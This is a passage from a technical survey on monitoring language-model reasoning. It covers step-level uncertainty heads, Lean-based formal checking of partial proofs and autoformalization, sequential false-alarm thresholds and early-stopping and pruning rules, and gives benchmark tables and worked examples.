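Internal activity can also help to judge whether a step is valid, a different task from forecasting the answer. In *Reasoning with Confidence*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers called uncertainty heads. Each head uses the model's attention to the preceding few tokens and its probabilities for the next token to estimate whether the current step is wrong. A head has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the larger process reward models in the comparison have 7 or 8 billion.

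Ni and colleagues trained the heads on about 32,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself labelled the steps, with access to the correct answer. They then tested the heads on steps labelled by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over two or three datasets. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores the share of steps that are wrong.

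| Method | Mathematics | Planning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Best uncertainty score that needs no training | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Uncertainty head, labels from Qwen3-8B | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

The scores that need no training, such as the probability of the tokens in a step, were barely better than guessing. The head did much better, and the small gap between it and the PRM on mathematics is impressive given the difference in size. Its lead on planning is less impressive because the PRM had been trained on mathematics. Combining a head with a PRM gave better results on all three mathematics sets than either did alone, which suggests that they pick up different errors.

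A head can score each step as soon as the model finishes it, so it could run while the model is reasoning. However, the test used only short, tidy solutions, which can understate the problem of false alarms. Unlike a PRM, which can check text from any model, a head works only with the model whose internal activity it was trained on.

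## Formal proof checking of single steps and unfinished proofs

The monitors in the previous sections only estimate whether a step is valid. A formal proof checker can establish whether it is, if someone has written the step in a language with exact rules. Much recent work on AI and mathematics uses the proof checker Lean. It can check each step of a proof without needing the next one, as an early monitor must. But Lean can't check ordinary prose, and even if every step so far is valid, the proof may be impossible to finish.

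### A short proof in Lean

The formula n² + n + 41 produces many primes: n = 0 gives 41, n = 1 gives 43 and n = 2 gives 47. Suppose a model tries to prove that it gives a prime for every natural number n, and has got this far:

```
theorem always_prime (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  by_cases h : n < 40
  · interval_cases n <;> norm_num
  · sorry
```

The first line states the theorem, which becomes Lean's initial goal. A goal is a claim that still needs a proof, together with the facts available for proving it. The other lines are tactics, commands that solve a goal or replace it with new ones. The second line splits the initial goal into two, one for n below 40 and one for n of 40 or more. The third line solves the first of these by checking that each of the forty smaller values of n gives a prime. The last line is a placeholder, `sorry`, which makes Lean accept the remaining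 goal without proof and issue a warning.

Tactics can be long, complicated programs, and some may have bugs, but Lean's guarantee doesn't depend on them. As Jana, Kale and colleagues explain in *ProofBridge* (2025), the tactics build a detailed proof in the background, and a small program called the kernel checks that proof against the axioms of Lean's logic. If a tactic doesn't apply, Lean returns an error that identifies it. The result for each line doesn't depend on whether the next line has been written.

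### What an accepted partial proof establishes

Suppose that placeholders stand in for the goals G₁ to G_k. Lean has then checked only that

if G₁, …, G_k are all true, the theorem is true

In the example, Lean has confirmed that if the formula gives a prime for every n from 40 up, it gives a prime for every n. This is correct but useless because the condition is false. When n = 40, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

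That theorem was false from the start, but a valid step can also lead from a true theorem to a false goal. The number n² + n + 41 is always odd, because n² + n is always even. A model might try to prove this by showing that the number is always prime, since every prime above 2 is odd. Lean would accept this step, but the remaining goal is false, so nobody can prove it. Every step so far would be locally valid, but the continuation value would be zero unless the model went back and tried something else. A remaining goal can also be true but too hard for the model.

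In an extreme case, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without its published proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. To leave out the proofs, it used an axiom that makes every proposition true. Lean's acceptance showed that the statement was well formed, but with that axiom Lean would also have accepted 1 = 2 as a theorem.

A prover can test the remaining goals before it spends much effort on them. The simplest test is to substitute particular values. In the example, the first value allowed, n = 40, refutes the goal. This works only when software can calculate each case. A more general method is to try to prove the goal's negation. If that succeeds, the goal is false. If the prover can prove neither the goal nor its negation, the question stays open.

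Provers also need to estimate which goals are worth pursuing. Jana and colleagues describe provers that search a tree of possible proofs and extend the branch whose tactics have the highest combined probability. If a branch has two tactics with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, its combined probability is their product, 0.2, so the prover would extend it before a branch with a single tactic of probability 0.1. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to choose each tactic, so they are only indirect evidence that the goal has a proof. Other provers, such as DT-Solver from 2023, use a value function, which learns from earlier searches to predict whether a search will succeed. A value function is a prefix scorer for formal proofs, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a prefix scorer for prose.

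### From prose to Lean

To check reasoning in ordinary language, a monitor has to isolate a step, translate it into a formal statement (called autoformalization), attempt a proof and interpret the result. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution concludes that the original price was $36. In the Lean version, the premises are that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price, and the conclusion is that the original price is 36. Lean accepted a proof. If the translator had written 0.6 instead of 0.4, the formal statement would have been false even though the original step was correct.

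Isolating the step matters because a strong prover can otherwise skip over an error. In the earlier sum, one trace wrongly put the total of the integers at 200, but a second error cancelled the first and the answer, 147, was right. A prover that only has to show that the answer is 147 will succeed. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a locality mismatch. Checking each step against the lines before it can also mislead. If the formal statement assumes that the integers total 200, Lean can derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction it can prove anything. A successful proof of a step after the first error may therefore be very little evidence that the step is correct.

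If the prover finds no proof, there are four possible causes:

- The step is false.
- The translation is wrong. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, describe students who factor a matrix as P = UΣV without giving the dimensions, which can lead the translator to treat the matrices as ordinary numbers.
- The prover is too weak to find a proof that exists.
- The library lacks a definition or an earlier result that the proof needs. Lean users mostly rely on Mathlib, a library that volunteers maintain.

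A prover may fail to prove a step because the step is false, the formal translation is wrong, the prover is too weak, or a library it needs is missing. Only a false step is a mistake in the reasoning. Proving the step's negation can confirm that it is false, but only if the translation is right, which someone has to check against the original text. More computation or a better model can help a weak prover. Missing libraries are becoming less of an obstacle in some fields. In November 2026, for example, Axiom Math released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which turns a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry into a library that other proofs can import.

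### How often correct steps fail

In *StepProof*, Hu, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) checked correct solutions to grade-school problems, so no failure was caused by a false step. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, translated the solutions one sentence at a time for Isabelle, another proof checker. Every sentence passed in only 6.1% of the solutions when the model had one attempt, and in 27.9% when it could retry each failed step up to ten times. A monitor that treated every failure as an error would have flagged 72% of these correct solutions even after the retries.

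Some sentences failed because they made no claim, such as "Make sure you see why this is the case." When Hu and colleagues edited 100 number theory proofs to remove such sentences and improve the order of the steps, the share that passed completely rose from 6% to 12%. They used a small model and only Isabelle's basic library, both of which lowered the results. *StepProof* also lets a user assume for now that a failed step is true and continue, much as `sorry` does in Lean.

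*Safe*, which also appeared in June 2025, used a stronger translator, GPT-4o, and a prover built for Lean. Its developers ran it on 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 competition problems. GPT-4o produced well-formed Lean statements for 30,809 of the steps, or 71%, and the prover proved 25,017 of those statements, covering 57% of all steps. However, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, judged that only 80.9% of the statements matched the original step well, so some of the proofs concern claims that are not in the solution.

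Of the steps that were proved, 56.7% came from solutions with a right answer, compared with 40.4% of steps whose proof attempt failed. The gap is modest partly because a solution can contain many provable steps and still go wrong elsewhere. Liu and colleagues call their checks retrospective because they evaluate what the model has already written (local validity), and call process reward models prospective because they predict where it will lead (continuation value).

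*Safe* gives every step one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. A tiny neural network then estimates, from the sequence of states alone, whether the answer is right. Liu and colleagues used it to choose among five solutions by Llama 3.1 to each of 500 MATH problems. It chose a correct solution 55.1% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the *Math-Shepherd* scorer and 60.0% for the two together. Two ordinary scorers together reached 59.6%, so the formal evidence added very little for Llama 3.1, though it added 2.3 points for another model. *Safe* could check steps as a model writes them, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on finished solutions.

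### Translators that correct the mistake

*LeanSide* (October 2026) is a closer test of unfinished reasoning, although its proofs came from undergraduates on a linear algebra course, not from an AI. The students wrote in ordinary language, and the system translated each step into a Lean statement with the placeholder `sorry` where its proof would go. A prover then tried to replace each placeholder with a proof. If it proved every step, the system then tested whether the steps together completed the student's proof. The system could therefore distinguish a proof with a bad step from one that was sound so far but incomplete.

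Experts reviewed 137 proofs from 23 study sessions. The system changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases, the translator had corrected the student's mistake. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't fit. Lean rejects that statement as malformed, so the translator, which has to produce a statement Lean accepts, puts the transpose back. Although it was instructed to preserve mistakes, it changed the meaning of incorrect steps more often than correct ones, and incorrect steps are the ones a monitor needs to catch.

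When the translation was faithful, the system rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps, or 4%. Its prover was a fast model that relied on a small library of expected lemmas, so unusual approaches often failed. These false rejections added up over a whole proof, and the system reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs. It accepted only one incorrect step, which it had misclassified as a repetition of a known fact and never checked.

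*LeanSide* also translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language, so that students can see what the system checked. Students recognised 83% of the unfaithful translations. Automatic monitoring doesn't involve students, so another model usually has to judge whether the translation is faithful.

### Local proofs as evidence

*FaithSieve* (August 2026) uses such a model to decide which formal results to trust. It first divides a proof into small transitions, each with the facts available before it and the goal it serves. A language model scores every transition for how suspicious it looks. The system then examines the earliest suspicious one and up to six before it, because checking them all would cost too much. It translates the selected claims into Lean and rates each translation for faithfulness:

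faithfulness = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score

A translation that keeps every premise (1.0) but badly distorts the conclusion (0.25), and has an overall score of 0.8, gets a faithfulness score of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If a translation passes, the prover has ten minutes to prove either the claim or its negation, depending on how suspicious the step looked. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive and doesn't count against the step.

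In one example, a proof derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 and concluded that a = 4/3. Lean proved that this is wrong. The correct value is 8/5, but the explanation printed beside the Lean proof gives 4/5, an arithmetic error in text that Lean's kernel did not check.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and doctoral students marked the first error in each. The table compares *FaithSieve* with a direct judgement by the same model, GPT-5.4.

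| Result | Olympiad: direct | Olympiad: *FaithSieve* | University: direct | University: *FaithSieve* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error located, or flawless proof accepted | 72.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Flawless proofs rejected | 21.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 6.9% |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 4.1% | 4.1% | 5.7% | 8.6% |

*FaithSieve* mostly helped by accepting sound proofs that the direct judge had rejected. It did not detect more of the flawed proofs. Its gain is still useful for a monitor, since false alarms are a major weakness of step-level verifiers. But the direct judge was a weak baseline, because on the university set it could write at most 64 tokens, too few to write out its checks. A panel of two critics and an adjudicator did only slightly better, at 76.0%.

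Formal evidence helped only when the system filtered it. On the olympiad set, examining the small transitions without formal checks gave 73.4% accuracy. Adding formal checks with the faithfulness filter loosened or disabled lowered accuracy to 70.9%, below the direct judge. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, most of the improvement came from dividing the proof into transitions and reviewing them in prose, which raised accuracy from 53.7% to 71.1%. The full system reached 74.0%.

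The filter often fails to catch unfaithful translations. Two experts reviewed 135 translations and judged 20 of them unfaithful, and the filter had accepted 13 of those 20. Some added an assumption that made the claim easier to prove, and others were trivially true. The evidence was still mostly sound because most translations were faithful to begin with. The experts approved 105 of the 118 that the filter accepted.

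### Lean as a source of training labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use Lean only to prepare training data. Their dataset, *LeanPRM* (October 2026), is for training a verifier that judges prose proofs without Lean. They gave Claude models about 17,800 theorem statements, mostly from competition mathematics, and asked for proofs that paired every sentence with the Lean step that carries it out, so no finished text had to be translated. The models got no feedback from Lean, because they would have used it to repair the mistakes that the researchers wanted to collect. The errors are therefore natural, which matters because models treat inserted errors so differently.

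Lean then checked each proof in order. Every step before the first failure received the label "correct", and the failing step and all later steps received "incorrect". Another model call used Lean's error message to classify the failure as mathematical or only syntactic, and it could repair a syntax error once. If Lean accepted the whole proof, this call checked that the prose matched the formal steps.

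Basic filtering left 13,007 proofs, and an audit of this pool showed that a Lean failure is an unreliable sign of a mathematical error. Claude Opus 5 read 100 of the proofs without seeing their labels and gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found an error in only 27 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

A second audit looked at the failing steps themselves, 30 for each of six kinds of failure.

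| Kind of first failure | Steps the judge found sound, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Formal: rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 |
| Formal: applying a lemma whose stated conditions don't hold | 26 |
| Formal: other | 26 |
| Formal: asking automation to prove something it can't | 23 |
| Mathematical: unjustified assumption | 13 |
| Mathematical: invalid bound in an inequality | 13 |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore removed every proof whose first failure was formal, which made up more than a third of the incorrect proofs. This left 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect. They contain 152,005 steps labelled without human annotation.

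The filtered labels still contain errors. The two mathematical kinds in the table make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If the judge was right about 13 steps in 30, at least a fifth of the incorrect proofs have their first error marked at a sound step. The judge may also have missed some real errors. One training proof was labeled "correct" even though its Lean code contained an explicit `sorry`.

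The researchers used the data to train Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning and then labels every step. For a flawed proof, the reward was

0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

where R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Calling every step correct makes R_i zero, so the verifier earns nothing from the first term. If the last two of six steps are incorrect and it flags only the last, R_c is 1, R_i is 0.5 and the reward is 0.65.

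The main test is *LeanPRM-Bench*, 200 proofs that the researchers kept out of training. Exact accuracy, the share of proofs in which the verifier labels every step correctly, rose from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same procedure with human labels from PRM800K gave 60.3%. The table also includes a model trained to solve problems rather than check proofs. The table's columns use different measures, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

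| Training of Qwen3-4B | *LeanPRM-Bench* | *Hard2Verify* | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| *LeanPRM* | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

The first column overstates the advantage, because the benchmark comes from the same process as the training data and follows the same labelling rules. The results on *Hard2Verify* and IMO-GradingBench, where people graded the proofs, are better evidence that the training generalizes. But they don't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones, because *LeanPRM* consists of proofs while PRM800K consists of solutions with short answers, and nobody has trained a verifier on the *LeanPRM* proofs with labels from another source. The trained verifier is still far behind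 the leading commercial models on both benchmarks.

The gain was much smaller when the verifier had to choose one of 16 proofs of an olympiad problem. It chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice.

*LeanPRM* marks the last step of a proof as incorrect if the proof stops before reaching its conclusion. In one example, the nineteenth step only introduces the letter S for a sum, and it counts as an error because nothing follows it. This labelling rule could cause trouble in live monitoring, where every prefix of a trace also stops before the conclusion. A verifier that has learned the rule might flag the latest step only because the model is still writing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test the verifier on prefixes.

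### Large proofs checked in pieces

Large formalization projects rely on partial proofs from the start. A team can state the main theorem and the results leading up to it, put a placeholder where each proof will go, and then replace the placeholders in any order. Once a result and everything it depends on have no placeholders left, that result is proved, even if no one finishes the rest.

The classification of finite simple groups is the largest example so far. A group describes a set of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the simple groups are the basic parts from which all finite groups are built. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a Chinese news report, that by August 2026 a team led from Tsinghua University had formally proved four important theorems on the way to the classification. The proof of the last one involved 30,298 statements with 186,187 dependencies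 between them, and the longest chain of them had 458 levels. All four theorems stood on their own, but a team member said that the full classification was still very far away.

Less than eight weeks after that report, Axiom Math announced the full classification. According to its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents under human direction had written about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Another Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says that Axiom had divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Verified pieces can therefore be completely reliable but give little indication of how soon the whole will be finished.

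The project also found a false claim in the published proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report a problem in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the major intermediate results. 虎嗅网 traces the problem to a 1986 paper and names the group PSL₂(49) as the counterexample. The team proved a new theorem to get around the gap. If the team had left the 1986 claim as a placeholder, Lean would have accepted every result built on it, even though the claim is false.

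### Where formal checking does not reach

Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the formal statement. Jana and colleagues point out that Lean's checker can't determine whether this statement means the same as the original, so someone still has to read the definitions and the theorem. That is far less work than reading the 15,000 pages of the classification, but a trace in prose requires the same comparison at every step.

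A faithful translation also has to capture the situation that a calculation describes. In the earlier problem about a farmer's eggs, the trace multiplied the 16 eggs collected by the 3 eaten. Lean would verify that 16 × 3 = 48. It could detect the error only if the translation included what the 48 was supposed to count, and a translator that misread the problem in the same way as the solver would leave that out.

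Coverage varies by subject. *FaithSieve* handled every linear algebra proof correctly but only 60% of those in convex analysis, a figure based on just 30 proofs. Wang, Wu and colleagues expect more difficulty in geometry and combinatorics, where a translator first has to find a formal description of a diagram or a counting argument. Claims about the physical world, or about whether a source is trustworthy, don't follow from mathematical axioms.

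Much of a reasoning trace, such as "Let me try induction," makes no claim that could be proved. An assumption that the model makes to see where it leads also needs no proof, so *LeanSide* marks every assumption as acceptable. A formal checker can confirm what follows from an assumption, but this doesn't show whether the assumption is helpful.

None of these systems was tested on the long, exploratory traces that reasoning models produce, and their token use would be a serious obstacle. In a test on 50 problems, *FaithSieve* with GPT-5.4 used about 125,000 tokens to check each short proof, which is 137 times as many as the direct judge used and nearly ten times the length of an average nemotron trace. With current methods, a live monitor could formally check only a few steps, and a less reliable method would have to select them.

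## Monitors in use: alarm thresholds, stopping and pruning

A live monitor checks the same trace again and again, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor checks a good trace 20 times, and each check independently has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The monitor would therefore flag 64% of good traces. Keeping the total at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per check, which would make the monitor miss many failures. Real checks aren't independent, because consecutive checks cover mostly the same text, so the total is usually below 64%. But the operator doesn't know how far below, or how many checks a trace will need before it ends.

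### One threshold for the whole trace

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, which they revised in May 2026, set a false alarm limit for the whole trace instead of for each check. Their method works with the scores from any step-level verifier or prefix scorer. After each step, it compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failing trace and in a successful one:

M_t = (likelihood of the scores if the trace will fail) / (likelihood if it will succeed)

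Suppose a verifier rates each step "good" or "poor", independently of the other steps, with a 60% chance of "poor" in failing traces and a 30% chance in successful ones. M starts at 1. Each poor rating multiplies it by 0.6/0.3, or 2, and each good rating multiplies it by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the first five ratings are poor, M reaches 32.

In successful traces, M stays at 1 on average, since 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.57 ≈ 1. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 20, at most one successful trace in 20 can set it off, because otherwise those traces alone would pull the average above 1. In general, an alarm that goes off when M reaches 1/α has a false alarm rate of at most α over the whole trace, however many checks there are. This is Ville's inequality, which also gave the limits on how often a nearly hopeless prefix can recover.

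The inequality requires exact likelihoods, which nobody has. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a simple classifier for each step number to predict failure from the scores so far:

M_t = (estimated odds of failure) / (overall odds of failure)

If 20% of all traces fail, the overall odds of failure are 0.25. A trace whose scores suggest a 50% chance of failure has odds of 1, so its M is 4. For M to reach 20, the trace's chance of failure would have to be about 83%.

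Errors in the estimated ratio can push the false alarm rate above α, so the method replaces 1/α with a calibrated threshold. The operator runs the monitor on labelled traces, records the highest M that each successful trace reached, and sets the threshold so that few enough of these values exceed it. Using the highest value accounts for the repeated checks, and a small margin protects against an unlucky sample. For a 5% limit, the paper's settings require at least 116 successful traces. With fewer, the monitor never raises an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the calibrated threshold can catch more failures than 1/α, but that the false alarm rate may exceed the limit for some calibration samples.

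### What the sequential test achieved

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. One was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. An agent (a language model that can use tools) looked up information, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the agent's chance of success after each tool call. The table gives the results for a false alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | Failing traces caught | Successful traces flagged |
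|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier, alarm when its estimate falls below 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Raw verifier, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| Estimated ratio, variant of the 1/α threshold | 84% | 41% |
| *E-valuator* | 78% | 31% |

The raw verifier's false alarm rate is so high partly because a threshold on the chance of success doesn't limit false alarms, even if the estimates are accurate. In an extreme example from Sadhuka and colleagues, 99% of traces have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance. Among 100,000 traces, the first group produces 495 successes and the second 500. Flagging every trace with an estimate below 1% would flag the whole first group, including almost half of all the successes.

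*E-valuator* stayed within its limit on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, its calibrated threshold raised modestly fewer false alarms than the 1/α variant, which exceeded the limit by only one point, but it also missed more failures. A 40% limit is also very loose. If one trace in ten failed, only 22% of *E-valuator*'s alarms would be correct.

On MATH, *E-valuator* did barely better than cancelling traces at random would have. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, solved the problems, and the *Math-Shepherd* scorer judged its steps. Stopping every flagged trace used 84% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original. Cancelling a random 16% of the traces before they started would also use 84% of the tokens, and would keep 84% of the original accuracy on average. The raw and calibrated verifiers did worse because they stopped traces so late that they needed more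 than 98% of the tokens for comparable accuracy. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest spending the saved tokens on new attempts, which might make early stopping worthwhile, but they did not test this.

The underlying scores were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and changing the alarm threshold cannot make them more informative. On MATH, many alarms came right after the first step. Sadhuka and colleagues take this as a sign that the first step matters for success, but the scores may just have reflected how hard the problems were, as those of the early hidden-state probes did.

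The guarantee assumes that future successful traces resemble the successful traces in the calibration set. A new model, a different prompt or harder problems can break that assumption. Even when it holds, the limit applies only to the average over all successful traces. If a sixth of them come from hard problems, a monitor could flag 50% of those and 2% of the rest and still meet a 10% limit. A trace also counts as successful whenever its answer is right, even if it reached that answer through an invalid step.

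Some monitors avoid the need for failing examples. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its monitor to healthy agent runs only. The monitor predicts each step from the previous ones and keeps a running total of the surprises:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + surprise − κ)

The allowance κ stops ordinary variation from adding up. With κ = 0.5, surprises of 1, 2, 0 and 2 give totals of 0.5, 2, 1.5 and 3. An alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold, which the operator sets according to how many false alarms are acceptable. This can catch a sustained change that no single step would reveal. But an unusual run isn't necessarily a failing one, and a typical mistake may cause no surprise.

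### A rule without calibration

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose a stopping rule that needs no labelled traces. After each paragraph of a trace, they make the model give its current answer. They count how many paragraphs in a row have produced the same answer, up to eight, and use a smoothed version of this count to measure stability.

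The rule keeps two running totals, both starting at 1. The commit total grows when stability is above its recent average. If it reaches its threshold, the model stops and returns its current answer. The abstain total grows when stability falls. If it reaches its threshold, the system abandons the trace and uses a fallback, which could be a stronger model. Each check multiplies a total by

1 + λφ

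where φ is the new evidence, between −1 and 1, and λ is a stake between 0 and 0.5 that depends on the earlier evidence. For the abstain total, φ is 1 whenever stability falls. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 10. The first fall changes nothing because the stake starts at 0, but six more in a row raise the total to 1.5⁶, or 11.4, and end the trace.

Ville's inequality applies here too, but α now limits the chance of stopping when stability has no real trend, not the chance of returning a wrong answer or abandoning a good trace. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times in a row, for example, looks completely stable. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend adding a calibration step when the risk of wrong answers needs a strict bound.

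They compared the rule with Conformal Thinking on three models and four sets of mathematics problems. Conformal Thinking calibrates its thresholds on 50 traces. The table shows accuracy within a given share of the full token use, including the tokens spent on intermediate answers. For Conformal Thinking, it shows the result from the best of three signals at each budget.

| Tokens used, at most | Conformal Thinking: commit only | Calibration-free: commit only | Conformal Thinking: commit and abstain | Calibration-free: commit and abstain |
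|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 35.2% | 44.1% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 56.7% | 44.1% | 57.4% |
| 80% | 68.3% | 69.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 70.7% | 72.6% | 70.5% | 72.6% |

The calibration-free rule did much better than Conformal Thinking when both could abandon traces, mainly because abandoning traces hurt Conformal Thinking so much. When both could only commit, the gap was at most about two points. The advantage also depended on the stability signal. When the signal was the model's confidence in its tokens, the calibration-free rule reached only 36.4% at half the tokens in the commit-and-abstain test. The rule's clearest benefit is that it transfers across models and datasets. When Lee and colleagues calibrated Conformal Thinking on one model and dataset and used it on others, it performed much worse, while their own rule needed no adjustment.

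### Settled answers and failing traces

An operator can stop a trace early by committing to its answer or by abstaining. The operator commits when the answer seems settled and further reasoning would only repeat or check it. If that judgement is wrong, the operator misses any correction a longer trace would have made. Abstaining is for traces that seem to be failing, whose answers are not worth having, but it sometimes means throwing away a right answer.

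Most of the token savings come from stopping once an answer has settled. With 80% of the tokens, the calibration-free rule kept 95% of the full accuracy by committing alone. Adding the abstain total raised accuracy by 0.7 points with half the tokens but lowered it by 1.3 points with 80%. With the abstain total, the rule abandoned unsolvable problems at a much higher rate than solvable ones, but the overall trade-off between accuracy and tokens hardly improved.

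*TRACES* detects settled answers from the text alone. Belkhiter and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise two groups of steps. Constructive steps restate the problem or recall a definition, and evaluative steps verify a result or state a final conclusion. The rule tracks

R = constructive steps / (constructive steps + evaluative steps)

A trace with eight constructive and two evaluative steps has an R of 0.8. After eight more evaluative steps, R falls to 0.44. When R stays below a threshold for five steps in a row, the system stops the reasoning and gives the model up to 100 tokens to answer.

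Belkhiter and colleagues chose these groups by comparing steps before and after the first correct answer, using only traces that ended in a correct answer. A model that has reached a wrong answer may well start checking it in the same way, so a fall in R suggests the model has an answer but not that the answer is correct.

Instructions to reason briefly can achieve some of the savings without a monitor, cutting token use by 20% to 60%. With a small DeepSeek model on grade-school problems, *TRACES* and two such instructions each saved about 42% of the tokens. Accuracy was 79% with *TRACES* and 77.5% and 75.4% with the instructions. The instructions worked much better with QwQ-32B than with the DeepSeek models. On two harder benchmarks, *TRACES* saved 10% to 37% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 1.8% to 14%. The main tests applied the rule to finished traces, although Belkhiter and colleagues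 also built a live version.

Studies of "overthinking" show how much reasoning a perfect stopping rule could save. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) divides the number of the first step that contains the right answer by the total number of steps, so an answer that first appears at step 30 of 90 gives a ratio of 0.33. But the right answer may appear by luck and then disappear. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) accounts for this by cutting a trace at many points and generating several answers from each cut. Its overthinking ratio is the share of the trace that comes after accuracy first reaches its maximum. Both measures require the right answer, which a live monitor doesn't have, so they show only the savings possible in theory.

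A good commit rule can even get the right answer from a trace that would otherwise fail. In *ARBOR*'s puzzles, between a sixth and a third of the failing traces contained a complete correct solution, which the model then abandoned and rarely returned to. Stopping there would have given the right answer. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect on some problems that the model got wrong when it used its full token budget. But most traces in which the model made another attempt after a correct solution still ended correctly, so another attempt isn't a warning sign in itself.

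*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a blunter rule, based on its finding that wrong traces often keep growing late on while correct ones tend to be short. Once a trace has used most of its token budget, the system replaces words such as "Wait" with a signal to stop thinking. This should save tokens on traces that are unlikely to recover, but "Wait" can also introduce a correction. In Tsui's experiments, adding "Wait" after an error greatly improved the accuracy of models without reasoning training. The rule's value therefore depends on how rarely a late "Wait" leads to a real correction.

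The usual way to stop a trace early is to insert a marker that ends the thinking and starts the answer. *Analysis of Spurious CoT Termination* (2026) found that models sometimes continue reasoning inside the answer, and that this extra reasoning tends to be longer when the early stop has saved more tokens. A fair count of the tokens saved must therefore include those in the answer, unless the answer's length is capped, as in *TRACES*.

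### Pruning parallel attempts

When a system generates several attempts at a problem, a monitor only has to select which ones to keep. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) makes this selection partway through a step. In ordinary beam search, the model finishes the next step of every candidate before a PRM scores them. With early rejection, the PRM scores each candidate after the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of the step, and the model finishes the step only for the highest-scoring quarter. Those candidates then branch to restore the original number.

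Cheshmi and colleagues report that this cut computation by 1.4 to 9 times without lowering accuracy. They justify it by showing that early scores predict later ones, with a correlation of 0.78 after 32 tokens and more than 0.9 after 64. In their simple mathematical model, each token adds an independent amount to the score, and the correlation after τ of a step's L tokens is

√(τ/L)

By this formula, a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the step.

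However, these correlations compare the PRM's score in the middle of a step with its score at the end. They don't measure whether the step is valid or whether the answer will be right. The scorer that gave 88.9 out of 100 to the claim that 481 is prime might give nearly the same score halfway through the sentence, and the two scores would agree even though the claim is false. Early rejection can therefore reproduce the PRM's judgements sooner, including the mistaken ones.

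The detailed results also contradict the claim that accuracy doesn't suffer. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems with the *Math-Shepherd* scorer.

| Solver and number of candidates | No early rejection | After 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens | Reduction in computation (128 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 46.2% | 39.6% | 42.0% | 45.5% | 8.4 times |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 1.5 times |
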